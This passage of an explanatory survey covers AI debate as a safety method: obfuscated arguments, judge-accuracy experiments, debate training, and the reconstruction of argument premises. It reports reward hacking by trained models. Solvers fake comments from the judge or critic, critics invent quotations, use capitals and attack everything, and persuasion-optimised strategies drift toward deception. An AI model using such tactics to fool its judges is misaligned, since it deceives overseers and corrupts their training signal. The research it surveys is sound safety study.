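Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater shows that it has prime factors by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. One of these premises must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without solving a problem mathematicians haven't solved. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof must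 be wrong without saying which.

A judge might see through this example, since factoring is famously hard. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe that is harder to spot. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that would be true if the false answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater assumes the claim, uses it to support the false answer, and repeats this with other claims. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 1,000. The debater knows that the argument is almost certainly unsound but not which claims are false, and so can't reveal them under questioning.

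Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20. If the opponent can always tell which half of the remaining steps contains the error, ten rounds of halving are enough to find it. If the opponent has to guess, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. In the other 98% of cases, the judge sees 20 true steps and an opponent who insists that something is wrong, just as the judge would if every step were true.

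Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, but they were less sure how much these arguments help a liar in free-form debates, where many other tactics are available. They found ways to counter some of those tactics. To stop a debater from exploiting an ambiguous word, the opponent can question a copy of that debater that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. To stop exaggeration, the judge can apply a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, to the probabilities that the debaters state.

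Better debaters may not solve the problem of hidden errors. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, hiding errors through obfuscation takes the dishonest side little computation, while the honest side has to solve a much harder problem to answer it. The original theory of debate missed this difficulty because it allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation. In 2025, the same researchers proposed prover–estimator debate to address obfuscated arguments. The experiments described below used fairly short arguments or answers that a program could check, so they are weak evidence about how often obfuscation would work in practice.

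### Judges who lack the evidence

Early experiments asked human judges difficult questions about stories they had not read, and showed them arguments for two possible answers. Debates of one or two turns didn't make the judges noticeably more accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with three rounds. Their debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that really appeared in it. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions. The adviser defended the right answer half the time.

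| Judge | Question only | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied the models' persuasiveness, for instance by best-of-*n* selection with up to 16 candidates, the method that made political chatbots less accurate. More persuasive advisers also made judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

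A simple model shows how this can happen. Let the appeal of an argument be *S* + *T* if it defends the right answer and *S* − *T* if it defends the wrong one, where *S* is the speaker's skill and *T* is the advantage of having the truth on one's side. A judge who hears one adviser accepts the answer with probability logistic(appeal). A judge who hears both sides chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry formula, so the probability of choosing the right one is logistic(2*T*), and *S* cancels out. With *T* = 1:

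| Skill *S* | Judge accuracy, single adviser | Judge accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 61% | 88% |
| 4 | 52% | 88% |

A very persuasive adviser convinces the judge whether or not the advice is correct, so the verdict doesn't show which answer is true. When two debaters are equally persuasive, their skill cancels out and the verdict depends on the truth. That alone would leave accuracy unchanged as debaters improve, but Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with skill. In the terms of the model, *T* must have grown along with *S*, perhaps because more skilled debaters were better at finding the decisive quotation, which only the correct side had.

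That explanation ties the benefit to evidence the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with weak models as judges, using mathematics, programming and logic questions as well as questions about stories the judges couldn't see. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not reliably better than letting them answer alone.

### Judges with wrong beliefs

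In the stories experiments, judges started with no opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who often started with a wrong one. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks these never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

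Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after reading the debate. The five experiments with people had 507 participants, about half of whom started with the wrong general view of their topic.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant improvement. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The contrast favours debate, but part of the gain could come from the debate group's starting point below 50%, since a debate that merely confused people into guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. With only about 100 people per experiment, 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing.

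After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the figure for the debated statement, but this estimate is too uncertain to show that the correction carried over. Combining participants' verdicts looked more promising. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Group discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

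Model judges mostly didn't benefit:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew the answers, so debate could add little. To create errors that debate could correct, the researchers instructed some judges to hold the right or the wrong general view. Debate then raised the overall accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7 and 10 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever view it had been given. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when it started with the wrong view. The researchers told judges both to answer from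 the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so Claude Sonnet 4 may have kept its view partly because it was following instructions.

### Rhetorical tricks on one side

In the simple model, the debaters are equally skilled, so their skill cancels out. This no longer holds if one side uses a trick that the other doesn't. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using four detective stories with known culprits. One AI model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the evidence differently but were told not to invent any.

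The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on early information, committing fallacies, using jargon, or adding length. In some debates they rewrote the speeches accusing the real culprit, and in others they rewrote the opposing side's, so a technique could favor the right or wrong answer. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a bonus for naming the culprit.

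Verdicts shifted towards the side using the technique by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. In an evenly balanced debate, 8.6 points is about 0.35 on the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model. A shift of that size would reduce an honest debater's chance of winning from 50% to 41%, but from 88% only to about 84%, so such techniques do most harm when the evidence hardly favours either side.

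The way Liu and colleagues selected debates pushes the estimate up. They tried every rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. The 8.6-point effect therefore reflects only techniques that had already worked on at least one model. This may be a fair imitation of a debater that has learned what judges like, but it overstates the effect of an average fallacy.

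They also left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate. The opponent had responded to the original argument, so it couldn't object to the added fallacy. The experiment is closer to Argument B with a weak opponent than to Irving's game, in which exposing the fallacy would be the opponent's best move.

The judges' comments suggest that an alert opponent might help them. The 88 people who later identified the manipulated side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they answered that question after their verdict, so some may have called the side they had rejected biased. Among the 242 people who explained their decision, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

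Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But each story always had the same speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the first two may have been easier.

### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Kenton's results raised the question of whether an opponent helps a judge who already has all the information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that it depends on the critic and the judge. In their version of debate, a strong model solves a problem and argues for its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, may agree or disagree. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check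 every verdict.

The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 score rose when a critic joined the strong model.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
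| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Finding errors is easier than avoiding them, and in all five pairs the strong model checked answers better than it produced them. But in the last two, the judge could check answers about as well as the critic, so it had nothing to learn from the critic's opinion.

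The judges in the last two pairs also worked through the problems themselves less often when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues examined transcripts of correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B, as judge, did so in 82% of them after hearing only the strong model, but in 31% after also hearing a critic. With a critic, it often reported the disagreement between the two models without testing which was right. Judges in the successful pairs checked about as often with a critic as without one.

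Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic must know more than the judge and that the judge must verify what the critic says. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The result still fits the single-adviser experiments. Most of the gain in the successful pairs came from judges no longer accepting wrong answers, and the critic's first objection produced nearly all of it. Further rounds of rebuttal changed hardly any verdicts.

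### Arguing for a position one doesn't hold

Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers, but most experiments assign the answers. An assigned debater may have to argue against its own view, which could make the truth look stronger only because the models believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), the same team as in the study of wrong beliefs, examined this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, and kept the 145 on which every model gave a stable answer when the wording changed. They counted each model's stable answer as its belief.

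All four models won debates more often when they argued for the position they held. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model on the same question, it preferred those *against* the model's own position. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and usually better supported by evidence. Debate results and quality scores for separate arguments therefore favored opposite sides, even though both came from language models.

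The researchers suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more effort and lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. Another explanation is that the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' opinions. On each question in the main debates, it chose the same position in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. Models trained on similar text probably agree on many moral questions, and a debater whose view the judge shares will win more often without arguing any better. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether believing a claim helps a debater defend the truth.

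### When winning follows being right

An opponent is most useful when it knows something the judge doesn't and can show it in a form the judge can check. Against Argument B, such evidence would be exam results showing that marks rose as steeply at nearby schools that still allowed phones. In the stories experiments it was a verified quotation, and in some of the programming problems it was an input that broke the program. An opponent is less useful when the fault could be in any of a thousand steps, when the judge doesn't check, or when the dispute is about what schools ought to value.

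Judge accuracy measures how often the verdict matches the right answer, so even a perfectly accurate judge would not be scoring soundness. If phone bans do raise marks, a win for Argument B would count as a correct verdict whether or not the argument was sound. In half of the manipulated detective debates, the fallacies and padding were in the arguments accusing the real culprit, and a reward for winning would have reinforced them too.

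A reward for sound argument would have to penalise those tricks even when the winning side uses them. Irving and colleagues suggested a partial version of this, in which judges are told to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes, even if the original question goes unanswered. This rule would make judges' answers to that question somewhat less accurate, because a debater with the right answer would sometimes lose for defending it dishonestly.

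## Training AI debaters to win

Most experiments on AI debate measure how well the judge decides without training the debaters. Training debaters with the judge's verdict as the reward makes winning arguments more common, including those that win only because of a weakness in the judge. A judge that is right 95% of the time in ordinary debates may do much worse once the debaters have learned which arguments cause its errors.

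*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early success. Models trained by debating copies of themselves on reading questions with two possible answers, and the judge became more accurate. But the researchers assigned the answers, and a debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. The training therefore couldn't teach a model to choose better answers itself, which is what developers usually want.

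### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answers. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. The team, at Google DeepMind, used competition mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school pupils. One round of training works like this:

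1. The model, acting as solver, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short objection.
3. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the objection, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both can reason in private first, and the judge sees only what they write for it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash family, started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

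Eight votes reduce random variation in the judge's verdicts, but they can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Adding other judges may not help much either. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven model judges and found no significant gain in accuracy, even as the panels grew.

Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the effects of training. They compared debate with rewarding the solver based on the judge's verdict, without a critic, and with rewarding it directly for correct answers.

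### Measuring the judge's reliability

A judge's plain accuracy can hide the fact that a solver has learned to fool it. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 70% accurate and tells the solver nothing. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends on how the judge treats right and wrong answers separately. Let *a* be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, *b* the wrong answers it accepts, *c* the right answers it rejects and *d* the wrong answers it rejects. Then

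MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

The result is 1 if every verdict is correct, about 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, each with 70 right and 30 wrong answers:

| Case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
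|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable judge | 60 | 6 | 0.66 | 84% | 0.64 |
| Solver fools the judge | 68 | 27 | 0.95 | 71% | 0.15 |
| Critic fools the judge | 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 34% | 0.07 |

In the second case, the solver's reward is high and the judge's accuracy looks passable, but the MCC shows that the verdicts are only weakly related to which answers are right. The MCC also falls when the critic exploits the judge, as in the third case. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

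### Results with and without a critic

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's accuracy rose, then declined. The solver began adding comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

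One of the problems concerned a boss who adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, while a secretary types whichever is on top. At lunch, a colleague knows only that the secretary has typed letter 8 and must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might already have typed letter 9 or might receive it after typing some of the others. The judge accepted the solution, which also included a claim that the critic could find no flaws, although this run had no critic.

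With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Its peak was also slightly higher:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The two-point difference is modest and is based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak above 99%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

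The drop in accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer with no answer key can't see when it starts and would stop at 72.6% only by luck.

The critic learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real, which won a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it hardly ever did. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but got no reward for doing so, and a critic told only to attack ended up behaving the same way.

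Kenton and colleagues also tried to make the judge harder to exploit without using a critic. In one attempt, the judge compared two solutions and chose the one it preferred, as annotators do with arguments in many quality datasets. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

### What a word limit fixes and what it costs

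The critic helped only because Kenton and colleagues restricted it. In early runs without a limit, its objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. As in the third case in the table of invented judges, a solver that earns almost nothing whatever it writes gets little information about which solutions are better.

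The remedy was a penalty for exceeding a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar peak accuracy. The limit applied only to what the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at length.

A good objection can fit within a short word limit. In one problem, a critic limited to 100 words correctly pointed out that the solver had calculated a minimum from a value that could never occur. A limit that stops padding can still exclude sound objections that take longer to explain. A critic could point out in 50 words that Argument B relies on a single school, but it would need more to show how a statistical adjustment had distorted a trial's results.

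A limit on length doesn't stop other tricks either. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. They don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure of the method, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a client's case as strongly as possible, whether or not the client is guilty.

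That defence is reasonable for the solver's answers, but the same model plays both parts, so the released model has also practised writing misleading objections. Wei and colleagues found that models trained to win trials with invented evidence later made more false claims in other tasks. Kenton and colleagues leave open whether debate training makes a model more or less deceptive elsewhere.

### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

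Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. This judge probably couldn't solve the problems and had to rely on what the debaters wrote. The solver quickly exploited it when there was no critic. Adding a critic helped the judge do better, but the critic easily swayed it by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem.

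A short rebuttal from the solver made the weak judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to what it reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. In one example, the critic hinted at a problem in the solver's calculus without naming an error. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and correct, which it was, and the judge accepted the answer.

The rebuttals improved the verdicts but did not make the debates more honest, since the solver also wrote in capitals and made accusations. Rebuttals did not help the stronger judge, presumably because it could already check most objections itself.

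### Critics that object to everything

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions.

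The solver's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on correct answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in strong, emotive language. In a longer version of the game, the critic spoke twice. It sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

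Solutions improved while the judge got worse, probably because Wells and colleagues measured each solution's reward against the average for other attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts only 10% of right answers but 2% of wrong ones, right answers still earn more on average, and training still favours them. That advantage disappears only when the judge rejects right and wrong answers equally often.

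Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always earns more by attacking, is not penalised for dishonesty, and has the last word. They suggest penalising a critic heavily when the solver shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The first suggestion resembles Irving and colleagues' proposal to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes.

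Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to how capable the models were at the start. Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model they used by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), because it could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them well. The Gemini model still had to learn both how to solve its problems and how to criticise solutions.

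That may be part of the explanation, but the word limit seems at least as important. Kenton's critic also earned more by attacking and had the last word in the two-turn game, yet the judge stayed reliable. Critics in the other experiment could write several hundred words, and when Kenton's team removed the limit, their critic came to dominate too. Neither team trained models of different starting ability under the same rules, so the effect of starting ability remains untested. Wells and colleagues also caution that their charts come from a single run of each version and that they put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the version without a critic.

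Studies also disagree on whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) simulated training by choosing the most successful of up to 20 attempts at a programming problem. When the judge had no critic to help it, choosing the solutions that convinced it raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and choosing the best critiques as well brought no significant gain. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. The best-of-*n* test used only ten problems, so it can't settle the disagreement.

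### Rewarding persuasion to improve reasoning

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) provides the most optimistic evidence for persuasion rewards. The researchers improved the debaters' instructions without changing the models. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rationality ("You use data to help your argument"), emotional appeal and deception ("You lie"). Debaters using these instructions competed in debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. In each of 20 generations, the researchers dropped the worse half of each family and had a language model write new variants of the rest. As a control, they kept the worst instructions in one family instead.

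They ran this process with two goals. Under the persuasion goal, a strategy's rating depended on winning debates, whether or not its answer was true. Under the truth goal, the researchers rated pairs of strategies on how often the judge chose the right answer after hearing both. They then compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used during the process with its accuracy on new ones.

Accuracy on new questions dropped less under the persuasion goal in ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of questions, and the difference was up to about 14 points. Reedi and colleagues argue that a debater who has to convince a sceptical judge must give reasons, and that reasons carry over to new questions better than memorised answers.

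A strategy can have a smaller drop without doing better on new questions. One that goes from 90% on old questions to 70% on new ones does just as well on the new ones as a strategy that goes from 72% to 70%. Strategies from the persuasion runs often matched or beat the others on new questions, but their drop was smaller partly because they did worse on the old ones.

The advantage was also largest in the runs with the least data. Some runs used three questions for the process and three for the test, so one verdict could shift a strategy's accuracy by a third. With 100 questions, the medium-sized model did slightly better under the truth goal. Persuasion may have helped in the small runs because a strategy gets a separate result against each opponent, which gives more feedback than a few correct answers.

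In one of the paper's runs, success in debate correlated with judge accuracy on new questions at 0.89, though including the family of deliberately bad strategies probably strengthens this correlation. In another run, rational strategies led for most of the process, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not make persuasion the only goal, because it can encourage deception. They also limited each argument to 150 words to counter the judge's preference for length, so their result, like Kenton's, depends on a restriction.

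### Questions without checkable answers

Judges can check mathematical arguments more easily than most others. A judge who doubts a step can redo it, and can reject a critic's false objection by doing the sum. In one of Kenton's examples, the critic attacked a correct solution to a logarithm problem, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. But a judge who hears that marks at Northfield rose because of an easy exam can't work out whether that is true. Kenton and colleagues expect model judges to find persuasive but unsound arguments much harder to recognise in such cases.

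In the mathematics experiments, the judge also decides only whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step should still win. This makes the critic's task harder, because a judge who accepts that a step is wrong must still work out whether the answer is wrong. If the judge had to assess the reasoning itself, one clear flaw could decide the verdict. In that respect, debate might be better suited to scoring soundness than to scoring answers, but researchers would need another way to check the verdicts.

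Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge in place of the answer key. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it would miss errors that both judges share, such as the bias Zahraei and colleagues found in all the models they tested.

Tricks that fool a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than skills do. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the model trained with correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on old ones. The model trained to convince the judge had a much smaller gap in reward between the two. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few questions on which a solver can fool the judge might be enough to teach it a habit it uses on every question.

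Better theory may not remove the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate to address arguments with hidden errors. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested this design using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

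## Scoring soundness by reconstructing and checking premises

In a debate, a fault usually counts against an argument only if an opponent finds it. A scorer can also look for faults itself, by writing out an argument's reasons in full and checking them one at a time. Logic teachers have long had students do this by hand, and language models can now do much of it. The method has five steps:

1. Find the conclusion and the stated premises.
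2. Supply any premise that the argument needs but leaves out.
3. Check whether the premises support the conclusion.
4. Check each premise against evidence.
5. Combine the results into a score.

### Writing out the argument

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme, and most everyday arguments are enthymemes. Argument A reports the result of a trial but doesn't say that the ban caused it. Argument B doesn't even state its conclusion, which is presumably that schools should ban phones. That recommendation depends on the factual claim that a ban would raise marks, so the two arguments can be compared on that claim:

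| | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated premise | Twelve similar schools drew lots, and marks rose more in the six that banned phones | Northfield banned phones, and its marks soared the year after |
| Missing premise about the cause | If so, the ban raised marks in those six schools | If so, the ban raised Northfield's marks |
| Missing premise about this school | If a ban raised marks there, it would raise them here | If a ban raised marks there, it would raise them here |
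| Conclusion | A ban would raise marks here (claimed as probable) | A ban would raise marks here (claimed without any qualification) |

The remark about parents who care drops out of Argument B because it gives no reason to expect higher marks.

Betz and Richardson (2021) built an early automatic system, *DeepA2*, by training a small language model on artificial texts to write out an argument's premises and conclusion and translate them into logic. About 70% of its reconstructions were valid. When they ran 16 different procedures on each text, at least one produced a valid reconstruction in virtually every case.

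A text usually has several legitimate reconstructions, and the traditional rule is to choose the strongest plausible one. This principle of charity is fair to the arguer, but it can hide the faults a scorer is looking for. Betz and Richardson trained their model to turn any text, even a fallacious one, into a valid argument. A charitable reader could likewise strengthen Argument B by adding the premise that marks didn't rise at similar schools that allowed phones, even though its author never had that evidence.

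Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, tried to limit such repairs. Their system, GAAR, looks for fallacies before it reconstructs an argument, so that it can preserve them. It then checks whether the reconstruction represents the premises accurately, includes every premise the argument needs and leaves out rhetoric. Its reconstructions of 3,175 arguments had about eight premises each. The original texts left about 41% of these premises unstated, so a scorer that checked only stated premises would have missed them.

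### Making any argument valid

Once the premises have been reconstructed, a program can check whether the conclusion follows from them. A language model first translates the premises and conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with precise versions of "all", "some", "not" and "if". A solver then tests whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false.

This test is easy to pass, because someone can always add the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". GAAR does this for non-deductive arguments. In the main comparison, all of GAAR's reconstructions were valid, compared with 81% of those GPT-5.2 produced at its highest reasoning setting when simply asked. But GAAR revises failed reconstructions until the solver accepts them, so its 100% rate is weak evidence about the original arguments. An earlier version of the engine also reached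 100%, yet a model judge preferred its reconstructions to GAAR's for faithfulness only 21% of the time.

Language models can supply a premise to connect almost any stated premise to a claim. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), DeepSeek V3.2 received a premise and a claim and wrote two chains of reasoning, one leading to the claim and one leading away from it. In a second study, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) told the model whether a premise supported or contradicted a claim and asked it to fill the gap. To get from "landfills smell" to "landfills are a bad way to handle our trash", it proposed, among other steps, that odour indicates poor decomposition. That added premise may be false, so a scorer would have to check it too.

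Adding up to four such steps raised the second system's accuracy from 43% to 56%, where guessing would give 33%. However, the researchers had given the model the correct relation, and they added no premises to unrelated pairs. The result shows that a model can write connecting premises when it is given the relation, which is different from recognising a good argument.

The validity check is still useful if the added premise is specific. "If Northfield's marks soared after the ban, the ban caused the rise" states the doubtful step so that someone can investigate it. The formal definition in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) similarly treats logical entailment as "only a mechanical completeness check" and relies on recognised patterns of argument to limit what an annotator may add.

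### Errors in translation

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary language into a formal one. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) finds that the field still lacks a unified definition of the task for first-order logic. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists common errors, including reversing an "if", misplacing a "not", changing a number, and turning a statement about particular cases into one about all cases. That last error could make Argument B look much better. If the translator wrote "marks rise at every school that bans phones" instead of "marks rose at Northfield", the conclusion would follow without any further premise, and the solver would mark the argument valid.

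Error rates depend heavily on the translator. People who checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's translations of GAAR's reconstructions found 99% of them correct. Feng and Hunter used an older kind of parser, which ignores tense and the difference between singular and plural, and a solver that treated similar phrases as the same. On arguments from one dataset, the solver found that the claim followed in 28% of cases without an added premise, 48% with one generated premise and 56% with three. Adding the premise that the dataset labels as correct raised the figure only to 29%. The solver therefore rejected many arguments that a person would accept.

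A failed proof may mean that an argument is bad or only that its translation into formal logic went wrong. *Prove What You Can* (2026) therefore checks each step of a model's reasoning separately and sets aside, without penalty, the steps that the theorem prover can't confirm. The proportion of steps the prover confirms predicts how reliable the answer is. An argument scorer could use the same rule and report "not confirmed" separately from "refuted".

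### Critical questions

Most everyday arguments aren't deductive, so a scorer also needs a way to judge how strong the connecting premise is. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued 60 common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes, each with critical questions that a listener should ask before accepting the argument.

Both phone-ban arguments infer a cause from two things that happened together. Someone can ask of each:

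- Could the rise be chance? That is very unlikely for the trial, but Argument B has only one school, and marks at one school vary from year to year.
- Could something else have raised the marks? The draw protects Argument A against this, and nothing protects Argument B.
- Is this school like the ones in the evidence? Argument A says that they are similar, which someone could check. Argument B doesn't mention it.

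*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the system that won a competition to generate such questions automatically. A language model received the schemes present in a text, with their definitions and template questions, and wrote critical questions about it. A second prompt told a model to act as a strict, sceptical judge and choose the three best. To score the argument, someone still has to decide how well it answers them. Training data is also scarce. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) notes that few datasets have scheme labels, especially in languages other than English, and that producing more requires expensive expert work.

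### Checking each premise

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole procedure to a difficult kind of argument, reviewers' criticisms of research papers. A language model reconstructed each argument, and a solver and a model judge sent back faulty versions. Fifteen graduate students in AI then spent 244 hours judging criticisms of 40 papers, including 1,748 premises, by consulting the paper, their own knowledge or other papers it referred to. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers alleged were wrong or had a false premise.

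Eight language models did the same checking. For four of them, the researchers compared two ways of scoring an argument. The model either rated its factual accuracy as a whole or rated each premise, with the argument failing if any premise was false. The table gives the F1 score for finding faulty arguments, where people's judgments made in the same way set the standard:

| Model | Rating the whole argument | Rating each premise |
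|---|---|---|
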